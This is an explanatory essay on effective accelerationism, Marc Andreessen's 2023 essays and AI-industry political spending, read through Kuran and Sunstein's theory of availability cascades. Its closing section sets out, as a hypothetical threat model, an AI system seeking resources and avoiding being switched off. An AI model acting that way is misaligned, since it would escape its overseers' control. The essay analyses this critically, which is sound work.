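# Effective accelerationism, techno-optimist manifestos and industry political money in the dispute over AI risk

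## What is an availability entrepreneur?

Since 2022, several groups in and around the American technology industry have publicly argued that fear of artificial intelligence is mistaken, self-interested or itself dangerous. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and whose supporters want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made a related case in his essays. Venture investors have also paid for lobbying on AI law, and in August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that spend money on elections). Critics call these actors "anti-safety", a label the actors reject. A more exact question is whether they are "availability entrepreneurs", people who try to start self-reinforcing waves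 of public belief.

In American politics, a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* traces this form to a 2010 federal appeals court ruling. A dark-money group is a politically active nonprofit that need not disclose its donors. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* explains that such a group can give money to a super PAC, whose filings then name the group but not its donors. Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws, here state laws on AI. Attempts at preemption have been frequent. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes how the Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a larger bill on 1 July 2025. Eleven months later, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a shorter version, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan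 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes.

### How a belief feeds on itself

The phrase "availability entrepreneur" comes from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a 1999 law-review article by the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein. They wanted to explain why Americans demanded costly action on some small risks while much larger ones drew little notice. Their account starts from what psychologists call the availability heuristic, the shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People with several friends who have AIDS tend to overestimate how common the disease is, while people who know nobody with it tend to underestimate it. The shortcut saves effort and often does no harm, but people underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma, which get little publicity, and overestimate deaths from accidents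 and electrocution, which get a great deal.

Psychologists had mostly studied the availability heuristic in laboratories, with isolated subjects. Kuran and Sunstein looked at ordinary life, where people get their examples mostly from other people.

In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and may know more. Suppose Ames thinks a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but goes along with Ames. Cotton would have thought the idea silly, but he takes it seriously because two people now believe it. By the time Entin hears about it, all his friends agree, and he reasons that they can't all be wrong, although nobody since Ames has added any evidence. A cascade can happen only if most people lack reliable information of their own. They must also differ in how easily others sway them, since otherwise everyone would shift at the same moment. A small shock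 may overturn even a wide consensus formed this way, because it rests on so little evidence.

In a reputational cascade, by contrast, people voice a belief to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may still express concern so that nobody can later call her weak on the environment.

The two usually occur together. If a doubter keeps quiet to protect his reputation, the next person hears only alarm and becomes sincerely alarmed, which might not have happened if the doubter had spoken. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible because more people voice it.

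A cascade can be local, staying within one place, profession or circle whose members talk mainly to each other and discount what outsiders tell them. Two local cascades can run in opposite directions on the same subject. In the American legal profession of the 1990s, a lawyer could lose standing in one camp by defending *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, and in the other camp by attacking it. In a movement that grew up on a single social network, a local cascade is probably more likely than a national one.

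The Alar scare of 1989 shows how the parts work together. Growers sprayed Alar on apples, and about one percent of it was a carcinogen. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), extrapolated from incomplete results of the manufacturer's rodent study that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer by age six. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had collapsed and many schools had banned them before its first announcement. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. Officials who might have urged patience had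 to consider how that would sound to worried parents.

The NRDC had planned for much of this. It wanted consumers to hear the message from so many outlets in so short a time that the story would "achieve a life of its own". Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as a costly mistake, though they also cite a rival account that defends the science. They add that readers who dispute one of their examples are not disputing the mechanism.

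### The entrepreneur

The paper defines availability entrepreneurs as people who "understand the dynamics of availability cascades and seek to exploit their insights". They focus attention on particular problems, interpret events in particular ways and try to make chosen information more salient. This makes them sound like cynical operators, as does the abstract's reference to activists who "manipulate the content of public discourse".

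Availability entrepreneurs can be found in government, the press, charities, businesses and households. At Love Canal, a toxic-waste scare near Niagara Falls in the late 1970s, the leading entrepreneur was a local housewife, Lois Gibbs, who with her neighbours took two coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. A footnote to the definition says that the agenda may rest on "any combination of selfish and altruistic motives". Kuran and Sunstein think that many entrepreneurs, perhaps most, more or less believe their own claims, since entrepreneurs are subject to the availability heuristic too and spend their days among people who agree with them. Someone can therefore be sincere and still fit the description, and a financial interest alone does not make someone an availability entrepreneur.

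The term applies whether or not the belief is true. Such campaigns can overcome public apathy about a real problem, and Kuran and Sunstein say that entrepreneurs "sometimes perform vital social services" even when they act as manipulative salespeople.

Their main corporate example is tort reform, the effort to limit what injured people can win in court. Entrepreneurs who act for corporations publicise cases of strikingly large punitive damages, such as the award of millions over hot coffee spilled at a fast-food restaurant. A single verdict like that is easier to remember than a table of average awards. The authors add in a footnote that they do not mean to call the companies' concerns unjustified. Opponents of a cap on damages have their own cases, in which juries made modest awards for egregious wrongdoing.

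Tort reform is the paper's closest parallel to the dispute over AI, because there too businesses wanted fewer legal constraints and looked for memorable cases. It also shows that a campaign for lighter rules can rely on alarm, since the companies wanted people to worry more about juries.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that an interest group with less money and fewer votes may win if it times its campaign well and presses the right groups, because a cascade multiplies a small advantage. Capture theory, a standard view of regulation, predicts instead that the group with more money and votes will win. After a cascade, the winners will appear to have far greater resources than the losers, even though nobody would have predicted the outcome at the start. This is a reason to be cautious about judging an actor's influence by an election result or by how much money it has.

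### Campaigns that calm

The paper examines three cases in detail, the third being the 1996 crash of TWA flight 800. In all three, the authors believe the public was too afraid. The accelerationists and their allies want the public to be less afraid, and whether the theory covers them depends on a few shorter passages in the paper.

The plainest passage is a footnote, which says that the same process can dampen concern about dangers that "happen to be very serious", and that the resulting errors can account for large numbers of premature deaths. This can happen because every cascade pushes contrary information out of view. If the first reports of a spill describe it as minor, anyone who sounds the alarm looks foolish, so fewer people do, and the rest take the quiet as a sign that nothing is wrong.

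Kuran and Sunstein write that where people treat women who report rape as promiscuous whiners, many victims stay silent. The crime then seems rarer than it is, and the next victim has even less reason to speak. Kuran and Sunstein also imagine a society in which global warming is a serious problem but people who stress its gravity get a reputation as fanatics. Those who privately agree then say nothing, and action comes late.

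Firms also act as availability entrepreneurs. Environmental groups used the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 to press for stricter safeguards, and the oil and shipping companies that would have borne the cost responded "in kind", talking about the "boy who cried wolf" and the greener side of their own operations. Past false alarms were a shrewd theme because they give a campaign to reassure people vivid material, which is otherwise hard to find. A disaster that never happened leaves nothing to photograph, and the press generally prefers danger to safety.

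Listeners also discount what industry says because it has a stake. If a hundred people call a polluted canal safe and a spokesman for the chemical manufacturers joins them with supporting data, most listeners will ignore the data and some will start to suspect a cover-up. But cascades also spread through incentives to agree. When a powerful lobbyist with a bad reputation announces that there is no danger, people may believe him less and still learn that agreeing with him is to their advantage. An industry campaign could therefore change what politicians say without changing anyone's mind, and a public poll would not detect that.

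These passages are enough to justify applying the theory to campaigns that calm the public, though they offer less evidence than the passages on scares. Kuran and Sunstein never follow a calming campaign from its first press release to its effect on law, as they do with the Love Canal scare.

### Five tests

The paper contains no checklist, but one can draw five tests from its definition and its cases.

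1. Agenda. Would the belief serve something the actor wants, whether profit, ideology or the public good?
2. Selection. Does the actor pick out vivid cases or coin memorable phrases, as campaigners did when they spoke of "a new Love Canal"?
3. Salience. Does the actor work to put those cases and phrases in front of the public, through the press, advertising, hearings or sheer repetition?
4. Social pressure. Does the actor use approval or shame, so that agreement looks clever or decent and disagreement looks stupid or callous?
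5. Spread. Do other people take up the belief and repeat it because they hear others repeating it?

Tests 1 to 4 concern conduct, and test 5 concerns success. In the paper, availability entrepreneurs "attempt" to trigger cascades, so someone who meets the first four tests but persuades nobody is still an availability entrepreneur.

The first three don't distinguish availability entrepreneurs well, since almost any advertiser or candidate for office has an agenda, chooses striking examples and pays to spread them. Social pressure is a better test. The definition also requires that the entrepreneur understand how cascades work, but Kuran and Sunstein require only "at least a working knowledge", and skilful use of the methods is decent evidence of that. The evidence is more direct for Andreessen, who praises the paper in *Availability Cascades* and says that startup founders are availability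 entrepreneurs too.

Spread is the hardest test to apply. A sudden change in opinion does not prove a cascade. If millions of people see the same plane crash on the news and each becomes afraid independently, Kuran and Sunstein would say that no cascade has occurred. Heavy repetition does not prove one either. Psychologists have found that repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, so a slogan that one committee broadcasts ten thousand times may well persuade people, but it still comes from one speaker. Better evidence would be unpaid people who pass the belief on and hold it only because others do. A gap between what people say in public and what they tell an anonymous pollster would suggest a reputational cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls for roughly this purpose.

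The same tests apply to people who warn of AI catastrophe. They also have agendas and memorable phrases. According to the paper, rival entrepreneurs can be expected to compete for the same public.

### Three kinds of dismissal

A cascade has to spread a particular belief, and "the fear of AI is overblown" can express different ones. It can mean that powerful AI won't arrive soon, if ever, that it will arrive but won't be dangerous, or that the talk of danger is panic or self-interest.

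The claim that powerful AI is not coming is a technical forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with how much accelerationists promise from the technology. The claim that powerful AI will be safe requires an argument about how such systems would behave and how well people could control them. The charge of panic or self-interest is about the people who give the warnings. It could be entirely true without reducing the danger, because on Kuran and Sunstein's account people can raise an alarm from selfish motives, or join one just because their friends have, and the alarm may still be justified. The oil companies' story about the boy who cried wolf is a charge of this kind, though the wolf does eventually come in the fable. Any attempt to explain fear of AI as an availability cascade is also a charge of this kind, so either side can use the theory against the other.

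Opposition to a particular AI law need not involve any of the three. Someone as frightened of AI as a bill's sponsors may still think the bill is badly drafted, or that one federal rule would work better than fifty state ones.

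## What does effective accelerationism claim, and do its arguments hold?

Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night conversations in Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms, where a handful of people began meeting early in the Covid pandemic to talk about where the world was going. Many of them worked for large technology companies, thought their employers were timid, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. The writer Nadia Asparouhova tells this history, with some sympathy, in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024).

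The name dates from 31 May 2022. In an exchange that Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces, one user boasted, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and another, who went by swarthy, replied with the name. The same day, swarthy published a list of principles on the newsletter site Substack, starting with the aim of preserving "the light of consciousness". Swarthy argued that technology and markets, together called "technocapital", are gaining power and nobody can stop them, though humans can still influence how the change happens. Swarthy defined e/acc as whatever raises the chance of a "technocapital singularity", after which new kinds of consciousness can flourish, but also warned that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life.

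That warning is missing from the movement's fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord posted on 10 July 2022. Most readers did not know that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer, until Forbes identified him in December 2023.

The "effective" in the name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can. Many of its members worry about AI. "Accelerationism" comes from the English philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s began to describe capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and will eventually leave the human species behind. Verdon and bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they add a mission and are much more cheerful than Land about where capitalism leads.

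### From physics to deregulation

Verdon and bayeslord wrote their text as a string of quick points. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Matter that takes in energy from its surroundings tends to rearrange itself so as to take in more. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation, and life began this way.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and converts it into entropy, roughly disorder. Living things replicate because more of them use up energy faster.
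3. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same process, since it finds patterns that help an organism get resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. A system like this can adapt only while its parts vary. Regulation suppresses the variance, and regulators understand the system too poorly to steer it.
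6. People should therefore let the process run and help it go faster. Verdon and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe".

Humans have no special place in the argument. Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and they think consciousness will have to move into non-biological material to reach it. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist. He and bayeslord argue that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its evolutionary offshoots.

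### What the physics supports

England's work starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post on the forum LessWrong that checks e/acc's physics, explains it with a billiard table. Balls roll, lose their energy to friction and stop, leaving the cloth slightly warmer. The laws of motion also allow the reverse, in which the warm cloth kicks the balls back into motion, but nobody will ever see it happen. Crooks's relation gives the odds:

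$$\frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{reversed path})} = e^{Q/k_BT}$$

Here $Q$ is the heat the process releases into its surroundings, $T$ is their temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, extended this from single paths to whole classes of arrangements, such as "a dish with one bacterium" (I) and "a dish with two" (II):

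$$\Delta S_{\text{total}} \ge \ln \frac{P(\text{I}\to\text{II})}{P(\text{II}\to\text{I})}$$

The left side is the total entropy the change produces, in units of $k_B$. For a population whose members copy themselves at rate $g$ and fall apart at rate $\delta$, the right side becomes $\ln(g/\delta)$. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that this minimum is zero only when $g$ equals $\delta$ and the population is not growing.

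England applied the bound to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole each time it copies itself, and the reaction supplies about 10, so the process can happen. Because DNA has a half-life of some 30 million years, it would have to release 16, so it cannot copy itself by the same reaction at the same speed.

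The bound is the minimum heat that fast, durable copying must give off, and it does not imply that an organism benefits from giving off more. England calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times this minimum, and he was impressed by how little it wastes. Verdon and bayeslord take almost the opposite view when they call faster consumption of free energy "more optimal".

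England's minimum for the dissipation per copy is also disputed. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) extends his formula to a population of $n$ replicators and finds that the minimum becomes $\ln(g/\delta) + \ln n$. This grows without limit as the population grows, yet a real replicator dissipates a finite amount per copy. The contradiction comes from assuming that replicators both multiply and turn back into their original ingredients at fixed rates per head. Real replicators can instead decay into waste products, so decay is a separate process from copying and no universal law connects the two.

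In any case, e/acc needs a claim that compares possible futures with each other, and Crooks's relation compares a process only with its own reversal. Suppose a molecule in state A can move to B, releasing $20\,k_BT$ of heat, or to C, releasing $5\,k_BT$. The move to B is then about 485 million times likelier than its reversal, and the move to C about 148 times likelier than its reversal. These ratios don't determine whether the molecule will go to B or C. If moves to C happen about once a second and moves to B about once a century, the molecule will stay mostly in C, returning briefly to A now and then. It will eventually end up mostly in B, the state that releases more heat, but will take around 15,000 years on average to get there.

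England and his colleagues went on to compare different outcomes in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the work e/acc's founders rely on. How likely an outcome is depends on its energy, how easily the system can reach it, and how reliably the system dissipated energy on the way. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) states that outcomes with a more dissipative history are more likely "given similar energy levels and similar kinetic accessibility". Some physicists have been less careful. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, concludes without qualification that systems tend to follow more dissipative paths, so Verdon and bayeslord did not invent their reading. But they left out the conditions, and in a system as complicated as a planet, differences in energy and accessibility can easily outweigh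 the effect of dissipation.

The result also concerns a structure's past, so one that dissipated a lot of energy while forming may dissipate little now. A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes a 2015 passage in which England conceded this, writing that the likeliest outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

Living things also do not always work better when they dissipate more energy. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. As they raised the concentration of its fuel from 1 to 10 millimolar, its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell, while dissipation kept rising. Their model of a body clock was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

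The LessWrong post adds two objections about scale. First, England's mathematics applies to a system driven by an outside source of energy, as sunlight drives the Earth. The universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the theory cannot be used to work out which outcomes the universe favours. Second, life adds little to the total entropy a planet produces. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight, and it turns that sunlight into heat without life. If the goal were to increase entropy, the best use of almost any matter would be to throw it into a black hole. A commenter replies that life might still be the favoured outcome in some smaller, well-chosen system. That may be true, but it would not be evidence about the future of the universe or whether a technology company needs a regulator.

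### Variance and fitness

The case for markets rests partly on the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In Verdon and bayeslord's version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a society should protect variance, and that regulation slows progress by reducing variance.

A small example shows how the theorem works. Take two equally common types, one leaving 1 offspring per head and the other 3, with offspring exactly like their parents. Mean fitness is 2. Each type is 1 away from the mean, so the variance is also 1. After one generation there are three of the fitter type for every one of the other, and the mean is

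$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 3 = 2.5$$

The mean has risen by 1/2, which is the variance divided by the old mean. The next generation's mean is 2.8. If both types had left 2 offspring, nothing would have changed.

The theorem holds, given its assumptions, and gives some support to the idea that a uniform system cannot improve by selection. But it assumes that fitness is heritable, that the environment stays the same, and that a type's success does not depend on what the others do. Companies and technologies constantly break all three assumptions. Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. In the example, variance falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.36. A free market may end in a monopoly in much the same way.

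The larger problem is that "fitness" can increase without benefiting civilisation. In biology it means the number of surviving offspring, so a strain of bacteria that resists every antibiotic is very fit. A firm's nearest equivalent is growth or profit, which often comes from serving customers but can also come from fraud or dumping waste in a river. Verdon and bayeslord use "utility" for both the energy a system extracts and benefit to civilisation, which hides this difference.

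Mean fitness in the example rose only because the less fit type shrank from half of the population to a quarter and then to a tenth, not because any individual became fitter. If AI systems were the fitter type and humans the less fit, the same change would count as an improvement under Fisher's theorem.

### Does an "ought" follow?

Even if all the physics and biology were right, it would not follow that anyone should help the process along. A reader of the *Notes* made this point in a comment about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The LessWrong post points out that infant death was also natural, yet people did not feel obliged to favor it.

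The same post raises a problem about choice, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can slow AI down, the universe's preference cannot be very strong, and if they cannot, a movement to speed it up has little to do. Swarthy's original list has this problem because it declares that technocapital cannot be stopped and then, in capital letters, that humans have agency right now.

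One answer from defenders of the thermodynamic view is that values evolve too. They argue that cultures whose values promote growth will outlast the others, so what people think they ought to do will converge over time on what helps them grow. That may be a fair forecast of which values will be common, but it gives no reason to hold them, just as a forecast that a party will win is no reason to vote for it. Someone can coherently want as much intelligence in the universe as possible, whatever it is made of. But the case for growth then rests on that desire, and thermodynamics is at most a reason to hope it will be fulfilled.

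### The argument about central control

Verdon and bayeslord have a better argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They say regulators use simple models of a chaotic, always changing system. Regulators see only part of that system, and reports lose accuracy as they travel up a hierarchy. If the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them suffers. Even total surveillance would not solve the problem, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human can understand. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that it is better to let many people try different things with a new technology and keep what works.

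This is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. He argued that prices bring together knowledge that is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could collect. The history of planned economies supports him. His argument seems to apply well to AI, because even its developers have often failed to foresee what people would do with it. The case is also political. According to the summary of Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Verdon wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive quickly and to stay beyond the control of any single company or government. People who fear AI often also want to prevent such control, and strict licensing might well leave a few approved laboratories in charge.

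The argument's strength depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Learning from failure through competition works well when the failure is a bad restaurant or a bankrupt start-up, but if one firm's error can kill a great many people, the lesson comes too late. Prices also leave out harm to bystanders. Hayek himself thought general rules, such as those on poisonous substances, were compatible with competition, and a law requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities is closer to such a rule than to central planning.

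If nobody can predict a complex system well enough to steer it, nobody can know that it will turn out well when left alone, either. Verdon and bayeslord candidly write of "having faith" in the process. Their argument is a serious objection to detailed control of AI. It is a much weaker objection to a few rules aimed at preventing irreversible disasters, unless they can show that AI will not cause any, which they hardly try to do.

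### Powerful AI without the fear

E/acc's hopes depend entirely on machines surpassing people and spreading into space. In *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White criticises both e/acc and effective altruism for treating super-powerful AI as "just around the corner", which she says distracts from the harms AI is already doing. Accelerationists are closer to the people they call "doomers" than to most sceptics in how powerful they expect AI to become.

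Verdon and bayeslord dismiss the danger mainly by changing what counts as a loss. One common fear is that AI might replace humanity with something intelligent that feels nothing. They answer that there is "no need to worry" about such "zombie" minds, because conscious ones would outcompete them. This would follow only if consciousness gave an advantage that no unconscious system could match. They offer no evidence for that, and say they are positing the link between intelligence and consciousness. If consciousness turned out to use energy and contribute nothing, selection would eliminate it by their own principle.

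The answer also doesn't address what most people fear, which is that AI could wipe out humanity. A conscious machine could do that as thoroughly as an unconscious one, and people might take little comfort in its being conscious.

In public the founders have been more moderate. Asparouhova reports that Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human welfare. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering" and demanded that people stop saying e/acc was against it. Referring to the people who warn about AI, he added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

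### How the label spread

Probably few people joined the movement because of its thermodynamic arguments. Asparouhova thinks it appealed to technologists, including many who did not work on AI, because it relieved the shame they had felt since the public turned against their industry in the 2010s. Verdon recalled thinking, "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." The movement also expressed contempt for "decels" and for people who settled for a comfortable job at a big company. Reputational cascades are driven by this kind of approval for agreement and ridicule for dissent.

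A follower could join by adding "e/acc" to a display name, which was easy to do and visible to everyone in the same circle. The New Atlantis names Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and several other founders and investors among the label's supporters, some of whom put it in their profiles. For a young founder, such a signal from people who decide on funding might count for more than any argument. It is impossible to tell from the profiles whether it changed anyone's mind. In *what is up with eacc*, a blogger puzzled by the movement guessed that some people adopted the label mostly to annoy others, because it made them look so villainous.

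There appears to be no published count of the movement's followers and no study of how they were connected. Know Your Meme gives a few figures. A joke about an e/acc flag got about 200 likes in June 2022, and posts that October did no better. In March 2023 a post by the musician Grimes drew more than 760,000 views, but she was asking how to persuade accelerationists to expand alignment research a thousandfold. Critics and bystanders evidently did much to spread word of the movement.

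The movement drew wider attention at the end of 2023. In October Andreessen named Beff Jezos and bayeslord as "patron saints" in his own manifesto. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days, and many commentators described the dispute as a fight between the cautious and the impatient. White, in her newsletter Citation Needed, dates the phrase's entry into the mainstream to this point. In December Forbes identified Verdon, against his will, as the person behind Beff Jezos, partly by comparing voice recordings. The same month Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", which brought the idea to people who had probably never heard of it.

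After he lost his anonymity, Verdon became a regular podcast guest. He also had a company to promote, Extropic, which according to Reason had raised about $14 million to design a new kind of chip for running AI models. Faster AI development would benefit such a business. But he was arguing for it under a pseudonym before the company was well known, and his financial interest does not show that he was insincere.

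The podcasts show more about how e/acc tries to spread its ideas. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale, who later gave money to Leading the Future, presented e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" that had become popular through viral memes. He added that societies tend to work toward the stories they tell themselves, and that gloomy science fiction had soured people on technology. Verdon has called e/acc "a memetic optimism virus". In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu recorded for a documentary, the longest early chapter is about "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a fiction that becomes real because people believe it. This idea is close to Kuran and Sunstein's theory of self-reinforcing belief.

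### Variants and present state

Others soon adapted the label. Grimes suggested "a/acc", for aligned acceleration. The most developed alternative is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that concentrated power is dangerous, but he does not think all technologies should advance at the same speed. He wants to accelerate the ones that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, so that safety does not depend on a central authority.

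Buterin also takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. In a follow-up in January 2025, he favoured legal liability for harm from AI and, in case that was not enough, discussed creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Verdon and bayeslord would presumably regard this as outright deceleration. Yet d/acc keeps most of what is persuasive in their case, including the distrust of planners, without appealing to the will of the universe.

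The 2026 LessWrong essay *the slow death of the accelerationist* calls e/acc "for the most part, dead", with hardly a mention on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts. This is one observer's impression, and supporters may have dropped the slogan because they no longer need it. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name, while other executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation without using the label.

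## What did Marc Andreessen argue in 2023?

Marc Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, as a student. He then co-founded the software company Netscape and later started Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He has written widely read essays for years, and the best known is "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011). In 2023 he published three texts that matter to the dispute over AI: a blog post about availability cascades, an essay on AI in June and a manifesto in October.

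### The post on cascades

Andreessen began *Availability Cascades* by quoting the journalist H. L. Mencken, who thought that politicians keep the public alarmed with imaginary hobgoblins. Andreessen called Kuran and Sunstein's theory the most important idea he had come across in 20 years. The post is undated, but he must have published it by 8 March 2023, when jasoncrawford (2023) reported in *Progress links and tweets, 2023-03-08* that Andreessen was "blogging again" and quoted the post's prediction that life will never again be as "normal and placid" as it is now. Andreessen (2022) had already recommended Kuran and Sunstein's paper on Twitter on 5 April 2022 as a guide to "the current thing", internet slang for whatever cause everyone has suddenly taken up.

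He applies the theory much more widely than Kuran and Sunstein did. In his view, news organisations, politicians, activists and professors all exist to start cascades and keep them going, and a startup founder's job is to start one around their product. He writes that most attempts fail, but that the successful ones have included Communism and Nazism as well as individualism and democracy. He also thinks social media has removed the barriers that used to keep cascades local. Near the end, he says that he is using the post itself to try to "spark an availability cascade about availability cascades".

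Andreessen understood cascades before he published anything long about AI, but the post doesn't show that he wrote the later essays to apply the theory. He calls himself an availability entrepreneur, but this means little because he says nearly everyone with a message is one, and the line about his own post is partly a joke. There is evidence of what the campaigners in the Alar scare planned, but nothing similar seems to be public for Andreessen's essays.

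Some readers have inferred a plan anyway. The pseudonymous blogger mc, in *Antimemetics*, thinks Andreessen "said the quiet part out loud". In mc's account, ideas passed from private group chats to platforms a16z had invested in, where people who wanted the firm's money repeated them. Such a reputational cascade is plausible, but mc offers no evidence for it.

Andreessen also warns in the post that readers cannot judge a topic's importance from the size of the cascade around it, or from whether there is a cascade at all. This warning is relevant to his later writing, because it implies that a wave of fear about AI is not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe.

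### The June essay

In late May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 6 June, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, wrote that people were "freaking out" over nothing. He had legislators in mind as well as the public, and Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

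In the first part of the essay, Andreessen argues that intelligence improves almost everything people do and that AI will give everyone more of it. He says every child will have an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders with better advice will make fewer mistakes. In published notes on the essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs objects that intelligence has also produced weapons, and that countries at war often want to kill a great many people, which better advice would help them do.

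Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to a moral panic, which he defines as a "social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. This is close to an availability cascade. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about electric lighting, cars, radio and other inventions. He grants that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why those people are not in the archive. In the 1920s, for example, public health experts correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison people. A reader who relies on a collection of false alarms will remember them easily and so overestimate how common they are, which is the error the availability heuristic predicts.

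Andreessen then takes up five fears.

1. AI will kill everyone. He calls this a category error, because a machine is not alive and wants nothing.
2. AI will ruin society by spreading hate speech and misinformation. He accepts that some content should be illegal. But he thinks that any system for restricting what AI can say will keep growing, as he believes happened on social media, until a small group controls what everyone else may hear.
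3. AI will take all the jobs. He answers that this assumes a fixed amount of work. When machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and other people get jobs supplying them.
4. AI will cause crippling inequality. His reply is that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many customers as possible, so it ends up in everyone's hands.
5. AI will help bad people do bad things. Andreessen concedes this. He would enforce the laws that already forbid those things and use AI for defence, for instance to find security holes before criminals do.

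To these he adds a danger of his own, that China will come to dominate AI because the West has held back.

His second answer is stronger than many critics admit, because a few companies or officials who controlled the information people get from AI would have a great deal of power. His fifth answer works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. They may be able to with software, which a company can patch in hours, but a new pathogen could spread for months before anyone had a vaccine.

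### The category error

The argument against the first fear is the most important, because a society could survive the other four harms. Andreessen says animals want to survive and dominate because those drives evolved over billions of years. He says AI has no such history, since it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and he thinks it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

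This argument has some merit. People do read human motives into machines, and films encourage them to. Intelligence also doesn't obviously require a wish to rule.

But the fear doesn't depend on machines being alive. A chess program has no desires in the ordinary sense, yet it still takes its opponent's queen because its designers built it to find winning moves. The usual argument about AI catastrophe is that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would do better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Whether real systems will behave this way depends on how engineers train them, so biology can't settle it. Andreessen's statement that people control AI doesn't settle it either, because the dispute is about whether they will keep control.

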